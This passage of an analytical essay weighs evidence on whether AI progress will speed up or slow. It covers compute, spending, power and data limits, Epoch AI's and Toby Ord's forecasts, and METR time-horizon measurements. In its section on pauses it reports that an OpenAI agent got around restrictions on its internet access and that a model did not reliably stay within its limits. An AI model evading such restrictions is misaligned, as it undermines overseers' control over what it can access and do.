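The 9 percent is also an average over more than a year of progress, so the latest improvements may have helped more than the earlier ones. A reading above the threshold couldn't establish that an explosion was coming either, because Ord shows that whether growth reaches infinity depends on the whole future path of the feedback. Strong returns at one stage may be followed by weak ones, or the reverse. He suggests that AI companies should report their generation times. Cunningham and colleagues want them to publish how fast their software is improving and how they divide their research spending between people, experiments and AI labour, because outsiders can now only guess.

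The current evidence therefore favours AI-assisted progress over progress that accelerates on its own, but by a margin smaller than the uncertainty. The calculation also leaves out a feedback loop through money. More capable AI brings in more revenue and investment, which pay for more chips that help train better AI. This loop and the feedback through software could together sustain an acceleration that neither could alone, for as long as companies can keep adding chips and the power to run them.

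## How long the inputs to AI can keep growing

The supply of chips, electricity and money for AI has been growing much faster than the world economy. No input can outgrow the economy forever, so this growth will slow down even if every technical problem has a solution. Forecasts depend on when that happens and on how much of the slowdown can be offset by better algorithms.

### How fast each input is growing

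Researchers measure training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into creating an AI model, in floating-point operations (FLOP). Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a likely range of four to six times. The largest training run of known size, which produced xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Spending has grown more slowly. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, the four largest builders of data centres, spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that by October 2026 they planned to spend $720–740 billion that year. A total of $725 billion would be 77 percent more than in 2025.

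| Input | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Compute in the largest training runs | 5× |
| Compute at the largest single site | 3.3× |
| Computing power of new AI chips | 2.5× |
| Electricity for a leading training run | more than 2× |
| Capital spending of the four largest builders | 1.8× |
| High-bandwidth memory for AI chips (2024 forecasts) | 1.45–1.6× |
| Papers submitted to a leading AI conference | 1.3× |
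| Text on the web (2024 forecast) | 1.07× |

The figure for the largest site comes from Epoch AI, which found that the record has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The electricity figure is also Epoch AI's estimate, as reproduced by Longterm Wiki. Nobody counts AI researchers consistently, so the table uses submissions to the NeurIPS conference, which rose from 3,240 in 2017 to 21,575 in 2025. The number of researchers may have grown more slowly, since AI now helps people write papers.

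Growth in the computing power of new AI chips has already slowed, from about sixfold in 2023, after ChatGPT's release, to 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees signs of further slowing, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before NVIDIA's next generation of chips.

Most of the 2.5-fold annual growth comes from spending, which grows 1.77-fold a year. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* estimated that the amount of computation a dollar buys doubles every two years, or grows 1.41-fold a year. Multiplying the two rates gives 2.5.

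Training compute has grown twice as fast as the supply of chips because the leading AI companies have taken a growing share of the chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Together with xAI, they used only 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI compute in 2025. If that share starts at 25 percent and doubles every year, it reaches 100 percent in 2027. The real limit is lower, because Google and Meta train their own models and other customers need chips too. A company can also devote more of its chips to one training run, but only up to a point. After that, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* argues, scaling can continue only if the whole build-out accelerates, and it already costs close to $1 trillion a year.

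### Why spending has to slow down

If the four builders' spending kept growing by 77 percent a year from $725 billion in 2026, it would reach $7 trillion in 2030, $22 trillion in 2032 and $124 trillion in 2035. The 2035 figure is about equal to the world's current annual output of roughly $120 trillion. Growth in the world economy would delay the point at which spending equals world output by less than a year. Some of the money goes to things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, but counting only half of it would delay that point by little more than a year.

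The companies' own cash is a much closer limit. In June 2026 Epoch calculated that capital spending by the five largest builders, the same four and Oracle, was growing by about 70 percent a year, while their cash from operations was growing by 23 percent. Epoch projected that spending would overtake cash around the third quarter, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*. The projection was about right. In the first nine months of 2026 the four largest spent $496.7 billion and took in $498 billion from operations, according to the Turkish report *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*. Google and Meta had stopped buying back shares.

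Companies can go further by borrowing, and the five issued $218 billion of bonds in those nine months. But lenders and shareholders will support this only if they expect a return. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend $1 trillion in 2027, about 37 percent more than in 2026. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports a Bank of America estimate of up to $1.163 trillion, or about 60 percent more. Even the higher figure would mean that growth is slowing.

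The eventual limit on AI spending depends on how much AI earns. Epoch AI points out that the world's workers earn about $60 trillion a year, so investing trillions of dollars would make sense if AI could replace much of their labour. This would raise the limit, but spending that grew 77 percent a year would reach even $60 trillion by 2034.

### Epoch's forecast for 2030

In its 2024 study, Epoch AI asked whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. That would take the largest run to about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, or 10,000 times as much as GPT-4. It estimated the largest run that each of four limits would allow:

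| Limit | Likely supply by 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across linked sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100s or equivalent | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch based its power estimate on Meta's Llama 3.1, which needed 16,000 H100 chips at 1,700 watts each, including cooling and other equipment, or 27 megawatts in total. A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would use 5,000 times as much computation. But Epoch expected chips to become four times as efficient, calculating with shorter numbers to double that efficiency, and training to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 gigawatts.

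The same run would need almost 20 million H100s. If one company can get a fifth of the world's supply, that supply would have to be about 100 million.

Data requirements grow more slowly than compute. A model learns from tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and stores what it learns in adjustable numbers called parameters. Training takes about six operations for each combination of parameter and token, and a common rule recommends 20 tokens per parameter. If D is the number of tokens, the compute is

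6 × (D/20) × D = 0.3D²

so 30 times as much data supports 900 times as much compute.

Latency, the delay while signals travel, limits the size of a training run because a model has to finish learning from one batch of data before it starts the next. Making the batches larger helps only up to a point. If a company trained a model at sites around an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre, each update would take at least 0.11 seconds, so 300 days would allow about 240 million updates. With 60 million tokens in each batch, the largest run would be about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. Delays between the chips inside a data centre can restrict runs to a smaller size than this.

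Epoch AI concluded that 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, with power the likeliest limit and chips the next.

### How the forecast has held up

The computing power of the AI chips made each year has grown within the range Epoch expected. Epoch forecast that the number of chips made would rise by 30 to 100 percent a year and the speed of each chip by 44 percent, so that their total computing power would grow 1.9 to 2.9 times a year. It has grown 2.5 times a year. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom alone shipped enough of Google's AI chips to match the computing power of 2 million H100s, the number of H100s analysts had expected NVIDIA to ship in all of 2024.

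The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* puts the world total at 15 million in January 2026. If that total also grows 2.5-fold a year, it will pass 100 million in early 2028, about two years ahead of schedule.

Power has kept up so far. The 2024 study projected that AI data centres in the United States would grow from about 3 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to about 30 in 2030, which implies 6.5 gigawatts by the end of 2025. Epoch AI later estimated the figure for that date at about 5 gigawatts, roughly half the world total. By July 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put worldwide demand at tens of gigawatts. If the US share hasn't changed, that would put the country ahead of the forecast. The largest sites already draw about 1 gigawatt, the low end of the range forecast for a single campus in 2030.

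The largest known training run was also ahead of the forecast in 2025. Fourfold growth from 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024 would have given about 2 × 10²⁶ a year later, and Grok 4 used more than twice that. To reach 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2030, the record now has to grow threefold a year. If it grew only as fast as the supply of chips, it would reach about 7 × 10²⁸, a third of the target.

Technical problems could also start earlier than the table suggests. According to Longterm Wiki, another Epoch paper found that with current hardware, training becomes inefficient beyond about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP because chips spend more time moving data than calculating. Better networks or larger batches could ease this.

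Meanwhile, memory shortages have appeared that the headline figures don't show. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, and manufacturers increased its output partly by making less of other kinds. Alderson reports in *Is the AI compute crunch here?* that the price of one type of ordinary computer memory rose from $110 to $415 between May and December 2025. He expects shortages to ease only in 2028, when many new factories start production. One price on a personal blog is weak evidence about the whole industry, but an almost fourfold rise is hard to explain without a shortage.

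Electricity is slow to obtain, though not scarce in principle. A gas or solar plant takes less than two years to build, but in 2024 the average American project waited five years for a grid connection, and a new transmission line took about ten. Companies can avoid this wait by generating power on site, as xAI did with gas turbines for its first Colossus data centre in Memphis. Epoch AI calculated that all the necessary power would cost about 40 percent as much as the chips by 2030. The industry can afford that, although building much more than 100 gigawatts would take an unprecedented effort.

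Delays already affect spending. In October, Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering data-centre capacity. Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said demand still exceeded supply. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) also found that demand for AI output was growing much faster than the capacity to produce it.

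### Data that models make for themselves

In 2024 the largest known training sets held about 15 trillion tokens, and the searchable web held about 500 trillion. Training on all of it would allow 900 times as much compute, a limit that would be reached in about five years if compute grew fourfold a year. Images and video might add the equivalent of another 400 trillion tokens, but nobody knows how much they would improve reasoning.

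Synthetic data, which AI models generate, could extend the supply. It works best where checking an answer is easier than finding one. For example, a model can write many versions of a program and keep those that pass a test. Epoch AI estimated that generating enough good data for a new model might take about as much compute as training it. Models trained on synthetic data may also get worse or stop improving, a problem called model collapse.

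Reinforcement learning has since made self-generated data central to AI development. The model attempts a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to good scores. Developers then need problems with checkable answers more than they need text. They can write more of these problems, whereas no one can quickly produce as much new text as the web already holds. But every attempt uses compute, and many kinds of work are hard to score. Part of the data limit has therefore become a limit on compute and on the supply of good problems.

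### How much better algorithms can help

Better algorithms let a company train an equally capable model with less compute, so they loosen the limits on chips, power and money. Published estimates of how fast algorithms improve vary widely. Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch found in 2024 that the compute needed to train a language model to a given standard halved about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold improvement a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. Cunningham and his colleagues assumed a threefold improvement a year and cited an estimate of tenfold.

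Estimates of progress based on the cost of running a model are higher still. Epoch AI found that the price of a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the level and the test. Cheaper chips and competition between companies account for part of this fall. Small models trained on the answers of larger ones can also do well on a familiar test without matching them elsewhere, so the highest figures are probably a poor measure of progress at the frontier.

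Some of the gains in training may depend on growing compute. Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT argued in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that most of the improvement since 2012 came from the switch to transformers, the design behind today's language models, and that the advantage of transformers grows with the size of the training run.

Suppose spending slows to 5 percent growth a year, in line with the world economy, while chips keep giving 41 percent more calculation per dollar. Compute then grows about 1.5-fold a year. Performance on many tests rises by roughly equal amounts each time compute multiplies by ten, so the last column below compares growth on a logarithmic scale:

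| | Compute | Algorithms | Combined | Pace compared with today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent growth | 5× | 3× | 15× | 100% |
| Slower spending | 1.5× | 3× | 4.5× | 55% |
| Slower spending and weaker algorithmic gains | 1.5× | 1.8× | 2.7× | 36% |

Progress would slow to between a third and a little over half of its recent pace. AI-led research could speed up algorithmic progress, while a shortage of compute for experiments could slow it.

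### Ord's case for a slowdown from 2027

Ord also expects a slowdown, but because the newer ways of using compute give poorer returns. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord*, he predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+" rather than in 2026, and suggested scaling would matter perhaps half as much as before.

His evidence starts with two charts that OpenAI published in 2024 with o1, its first reasoning model. When the model could think 100 times as long, its score on a mathematics competition rose from about 20 to 80 percent. When it received 100 times as much reinforcement learning, its score rose only from about 33 to 66 percent. At that rate, going from 20 to 80 percent would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

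This was still a bargain at first, because reinforcement learning used so little compute compared with pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from text. Each row below multiplies reinforcement learning by ten:

| Reinforcement learning, as a multiple of pretraining | Total training compute | Increase in total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 9% |
| 1 | 2 | 82% |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5× |
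| 100 | 101 | 9.2× |

A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached the third row by July 2025. Ord thought other companies had about one more cheap tenfold increase left, and then another they could afford, so he expected the slowdown in 2027.

The alternative is to let models think for longer, but companies pay for that every time someone uses the model. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord used data from METR to divide the cost of a model doing a task by the hours a person would need for it. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. OpenAI's o3 cost about $40 an hour at its cheapest but $350 on tasks at its time horizon of an hour and a half, compared with $120 for a human engineer. Ord cautioned that he had data for only a few models and that METR's prices for OpenAI's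 models were estimates, perhaps several times too high.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this but disputes how long the high costs last. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27 percent of a set of hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, but the total cost fell roughly threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year. Epoch AI puts the general rate at very roughly five- to tenfold a year. At the upper end, a task that costs $50,000 when AI can first do it would cost $500 two years later.

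It also describes the figure of 10,000 as doubtful, because Ord had to read slopes from charts without numbers on one axis. In another study, a newer reinforcement learning method improved more than twice as steeply with compute as an older one. That study used much less compute than o1, so it shows that the slope can change, but not how steep it is for the largest models.

The two arguments about cost are partly compatible. Suppose the newest abilities cost three times as much to use each year, while the cost of any existing ability falls sevenfold a year. An ability that appears in year s then has a relative cost in year t of

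3^s / 7^(t − s)

which equals 1 when s is about 0.64t. After ten years, a customer with a fixed budget per task would have what the best models could do after 6.4 years. High costs for any one ability would be temporary, as Epoch argues, but affordable AI would advance only about two-thirds as fast as the most expensive AI, and the gap between them would keep growing, as Ord expects.

Late 2026 is too early to test his date. The date roughly matches the point at which the leading companies can no longer take a larger share of the chip supply, and so can grow no faster than the supply does. Both causes could therefore contribute to a slowdown in 2027 and 2028.

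### Shortages, lost confidence and deliberate pauses

According to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, it is still feasible for compute, investment, data, hardware and energy to keep growing on trend until 2030. The most likely causes of a slowdown on its list are shortages of chips or energy, a loss of confidence among investors, and strict regulation. Any of these could produce the same flat line on a graph of AI progress, but each would affect markets differently.

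A shortage pushes up prices and lengthens queues, as happened with memory in 2025. If investors lost confidence, companies would cancel orders and prices would fall instead. Some signs of financial strain appeared in October 2026, when Alphabet's shares fell almost 13 percent in a day after its quarterly results, although weak search growth also worried investors. The four builders' free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, had fallen by 70 percent in a year. Because demand still exceeds supply, the evidence for late 2026 suggests that shortages are the tighter limit and that money is the next one.

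Developers can also choose to pause training when these inputs are plentiful. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks that summer and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August because of safety concerns. In September it stopped training its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

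Short pauses have little effect on the long-run trend. If training compute grows fivefold a year, it grows by about 6 percent in two weeks. A company that paused for a year would fall further behind, but if it kept installing chips at the recent rate, it would restart with about 2.5 times as much computing power and could catch up quickly. It couldn't catch up as quickly if it had gone that year without new chips or money.

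A pause can also affect releases more than research. In *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), Reuters said OpenAI had dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model didn't reliably stay within the limits it was given. A graph of public releases would show no progress from that model, even though the company had already built it.

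## Whether AI progress is already flattening

The inputs to AI may grow more slowly from 2027, but model progress could also stall while chips and money are still plentiful. In February 2026, three researchers fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizon, the best-known measure of AI progress, and found that growth had passed its inflection point in June 2025. Later models went well above the ceiling implied by that curve, which refutes the curve but doesn't show where the real ceiling is.

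### How METR measures progress

METR tests models on tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can mark automatically. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs the AI model six times on each task and fits a curve for its chance of success:

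p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and β is how sharply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t = h, the model has a 50% chance of success, so h is its 50% time horizon. A model with h = 2 hours and β = 1 would succeed on 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. This curve is also logistic, but it relates a single model's success to task length, so it has no bearing on whether h follows an S-curve over the years.

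The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works. Models usually finish several times faster than people. The horizon also averages over uneven abilities. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Most of the values below come from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The Claude Opus 4.5 value comes from METR's announcement, quoted in *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*, and is based on an older set of tasks.

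| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (older tasks) | November 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 6 hours | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
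| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | – |

The horizon doubled about every six months between GPT-4 and o1, roughly every four months from o1 to GPT-5, and every three months from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6. This looks like acceleration, but the last figure is very uncertain. The last doubling time was eight months if Opus 4.6's true horizon was 5 hours, and six weeks if it was 66 hours. David Rein of METR emphasized on Twitter how noisy these estimates are.

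METR has also revised the series. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes its move in January 2026 to a larger set of tasks, which increased the total from 170 to 228 and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. With the new tasks, the upper bound for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. In March METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that discourages extreme values in a fitted curve, and the estimate for Opus 4.6 fell from 14.5 hours to about 12. This drop equals about a quarter of a doubling, or one month of progress.

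Long horizons are hard to measure because estimating them requires tasks that the model fails. When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* gives an extreme example for a different measure, in which the model can't write out its reasoning. Astra did so well on the available tests that the fitted horizon was 150 minutes. Adding ten imaginary tests with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assuming Astra would fail them all, cut it to 19 minutes.

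Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) address this problem by using much longer tasks in METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizons. METR treats the human time for each task as exact, although that figure often rests on a few attempts and ignores the people who failed. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for these uncertainties and found that doubling times changed by less than 10 percent. An error shared by all the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but it would affect old and new models alike. The doubling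 time could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more capable people, which the published data can't rule out.

Multiplying the time a task takes humans by ten does not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. AI time horizons grew more slowly from GPT-4 to o1, when they were mostly in this easier range, and have grown faster since then in a harder range. Fithian's correction for difficulty therefore makes it less likely that progress had begun to slow by early 2026.

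### The S-curve of February 2026

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, used 15 models that METR counted as state of the art, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. METR's original study had also tried an S-curve, but had put the inflection point far in the future. The three researchers, from the University of Pennsylvania, fitted

h = γ / (1 + e^(−(δ₁d + δ₂)))

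where d is a model's release date and γ is the ceiling. Their inflection point was 6 June 2025.

They also proposed a reason for progress to flatten. Since o1, developers have trained language models to reason through a problem before answering. Ge and his colleagues treat this as a separate technology that multiplies what the base model can do:

h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The base and reasoning terms each follow an S-curve, and the reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning. The fit puts the inflection point of the base curve in November 2024, soon after the first reasoning model came out, and that of the reasoning curve in June 2026. On this account, gains from reasoning hid a slowdown in base models, much as a successor technology keeps an envelope curve rising. Without another breakthrough, total progress would then plateau.

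To support this, they proved a theorem about a simpler case. Multiply k S-curves of equal steepness, with inflection points at α, 2α and so on up to kα, where α is at least 2. Before time zero, the product grows roughly as e^(kx). After the last inflection point it is within a factor of four of its ceiling. In between it is roughly

exp(−(α/2) × (k − x/α)²)

which can look exponential over a short stretch.

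But the growth rate of this product is about k − x/α, so it falls each time one of the curves flattens. With three curves and inflection points at times 4, 8 and 12, the growth rate is about 3 at time 0, 2 at time 6, 1 at time 10 and 0.1 at time 14. METR's series instead sped up when reasoning arrived. The researchers' fitted model can produce such a speed-up because its reasoning term starts late and has its own steepness. The theorem therefore shows well how several plateaus can combine into steady-looking growth, but it doesn't describe what happened in 2024 and 2025.

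### What the fit could not show

Ge and his colleagues compared five curves by their mean squared error on the 15 horizons. The square root gives a typical error in minutes:

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical error (minutes) | What the fit minimized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 | 5 | Squared error in the horizon |
| Base and reasoning, both S-curves | 204 | 14 | Error in predicting task results |
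| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 | Squared error in the logarithm |
| Base and reasoning, flexible curves | 512 | 23 | Error in predicting task results |
| Base and reasoning, both exponential | 2,875 | 54 | Error in predicting task results |

The single S-curve has by far the smallest error in the second column, but it is the only curve the researchers fitted by minimizing that error. The flexible curves do worse than METR's plain exponential, although they can take many more shapes, so the ranking depends heavily on how the researchers fitted each curve. They also tested each curve on the same data they had used to fit it. Such an in-sample test can't show which curve predicts best, and it favours curves with more adjustable parameters.

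Measuring errors in minutes also gives most of the weight to the newest models. Predicting 5 minutes for GPT-3.5 instead of 30 seconds is a tenfold error, but it adds only 20 to the sum of squares. Predicting 123 minutes for GPT-5 instead of 137 is a 10 percent error, and it adds nearly 200. A handful of results from 2025 therefore determined where the S-curve bent. Using logarithms gives equal percentage errors equal weight, which suits these data better because the uncertainty in a horizon is roughly proportional to its length, with intervals running from less than half the estimate to several times as much.

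The paper doesn't state the ceiling of the single S-curve, but we can estimate it because a logistic curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection point. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives horizons of 92 minutes for OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, and 110 minutes for xAI's Grok 4, from July. Interpolating between them gives about 103 minutes at the inflection point on 6 June, so the ceiling was about 206 minutes, or just under three and a half hours. The fitted curve didn't pass exactly through these points, so this estimate could be off by some minutes.

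METR had already published an estimate above the ceiling in December 2025, 4 hours 49 minutes for Opus 4.5, but that model isn't among the 15. That estimate wasn't decisive, because its confidence interval reached down to 1 hour 49 minutes. Opus 4.6 followed eleven days after the paper, with a lower bound of 5 hours. The new set of tasks gives longer horizons, about 3 hours for GPT-5 instead of 2 hours 17 minutes, and raising the ceiling in proportion puts it at about 4.5 hours. Opus 4.6 was probably above that, and Mythos Preview was more than three times as high.

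The curve with separate base and reasoning terms is harder to refute because it stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and flattened only afterwards. If the horizon had kept doubling every seven months, as in METR's original trend, it would have risen from GPT-5's level to about 5 hours by April 2026, or between 6 and 7 hours on the new tasks. Mythos Preview's 16 hours was well above both forecasts. This counts against the fitted numbers, but reasoning could still flatten later and at a higher level.

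Ge and his colleagues described continued exponential growth as plausible, said that data alone couldn't rule out either view, and offered their model as an alternative rather than a rebuttal. They also acknowledged that nobody had validated the assumption that base ability and reasoning multiply. But in their abstract they made the bolder claim that the data didn't support exponential growth "even in shorter-term horizons", and the next few AI models contradicted that.

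### Why early data hide a ceiling

METR rejects S-curves partly because the left side of a logistic looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data can lead to "wildly different asymptotes". Suppose two technologies start at 1 and grow at the same initial rate, but one has a ceiling of 100 and the other a ceiling of 10,000:

| Exponential with the same initial rate | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 10,000 | Ratio |
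|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 10.0 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 50 | 99 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 909 | 10 |

One curve's ceiling is a hundred times the other's, but the two curves differ by only 9 percent after the exponential has grown tenfold. Even with the new tasks, the upper bound for Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the estimate. The curves don't differ by a factor of 2.3 until the lower one reaches about 58 percent of its ceiling, which is past its inflection point. That takes more than two years if the initial doubling time is four months.

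Measuring many models helps because random errors partly cancel out. But the fit also has to distinguish a real bend from ordinary variation between releases, since companies don't bring out equally good models at equal intervals.

The same difficulty weakens METR's own case. An exponential fits the early part of both curves almost perfectly, so METR's good fit is little evidence that the ceiling is far away. It does show that progress hadn't slowed noticeably by the latest measurements.

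### Why percentage scores always flatten

Most tests of AI report the percentage of questions that a model answers correctly, which can't exceed 100. Scores therefore have to level off even if the models keep improving at the same rate.

Test designers often assume that the chance of a correct answer is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question and a is how sharply the question separates weaker models from stronger ones. Suppose every question has a = 1 and b = 0, and ability rises by exactly one unit a year:

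| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Score | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% |

Progress seems to speed up over the first four scores and to run out over the last four, but both patterns come from how the test is built. A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them.

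Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes how researchers replace a test with a harder one as soon as models master it. Scores on the two tests aren't comparable, so forecasters have no long trend to extend. METR's horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) both avoid this by putting tests of different difficulty on one scale that has no maximum. But they still depend on having tests that the best models fail, so they can saturate too, which is the problem behind METR's warning about values above 16 hours.

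### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared recent progress with the trend since 2023 on four such scales: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index from WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine-learning code with only five attempts and no outside tools.

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each:

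- a straight line
- two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest
- a line that may change slope once, wherever the data suggest
- five curves that get steeper with time: a line with a logarithmic term, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential and a hyperbola.

On these scales, a straight line already means rapid growth. If the logarithm of the time horizon rises linearly, for example, the horizon itself grows exponentially.

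Epoch AI compared the curves using a form of cross-validation that imitates forecasting. It fitted each curve to the early results, predicted the later ones, then added one more result and repeated. The main score was the average error on results up to six months ahead. This is a much fairer test than in-sample error, which a more flexible curve can lower without predicting new results any better. Epoch AI then left out individual results to check whether a different curve would score best.

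For three of the four measures, the pair of lines predicted best. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several of the steepening curves predicted nearly as well, so the data couldn't establish an exact growth rate or distinguish a single change of pace from continuing acceleration. WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't trained models for its unusual conditions, but it also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

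None of the eight curves has a ceiling, so an S-curve could not have been the best fit. The separate line for reasoning models could still have been flatter than the other line, but it was steeper on three measures.

Epoch AI and Ge's group largely agree that reasoning drove the recent gains, but disagree about what will happen next. An essay on the same METR data, *METR Time Horizons*, takes a position between them. It estimates that the horizon is growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and expects growth to return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of computing power. Ord similarly argues that the increases in reinforcement learning that need little computing power are running out.

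By November there was evidence of a further speed-up at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarizes METR's report on its 11-week investigation of the company. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with research. It saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks. METR's result is stronger than Anthropic's own earlier figures, which had shown no sustained twofold acceleration.

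Outsiders can't fully check that result, because Anthropic had METR redact some of the evidence and much of the acceleration appears only in Anthropic's unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that someone who looked only at public models could interpret the data as a single step up at Mythos with no change in the rate of progress. Including the internal models makes that interpretation much harder to defend.

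The acceleration is more certain than its cause. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam notes that much of Anthropic's rise came from catching up with its rivals. He also cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. If they are right, the acceleration would fade as spending slows.

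### Work that is hard to check

All of these measures favour tasks that a computer can mark, and developers can use the same kind of marking to train their models. The acceleration Epoch AI found may therefore not extend to other work, as Epoch AI acknowledges.

The November update from METR included some tasks that depend on judgment. In one, AI models designed new tests for AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments worse than people did. These results show that models are weaker at such work, but one round of tests can't show how fast they are improving at it.

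Naam has better evidence about the rate. He used figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI, and looked at the 80% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes four times out of five. Mythos Preview's horizon was about 4 hours on METR's tasks. In real work, the horizon was about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Extrapolations from the ECI and METR's data gave horizons 41 and 33 times as long.

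Part of this gap arises because METR's testers are skilled but new to each task. Someone who already knows the project may be up to ten times as fast, and a tenfold difference would leave a gap of three- to fourfold.

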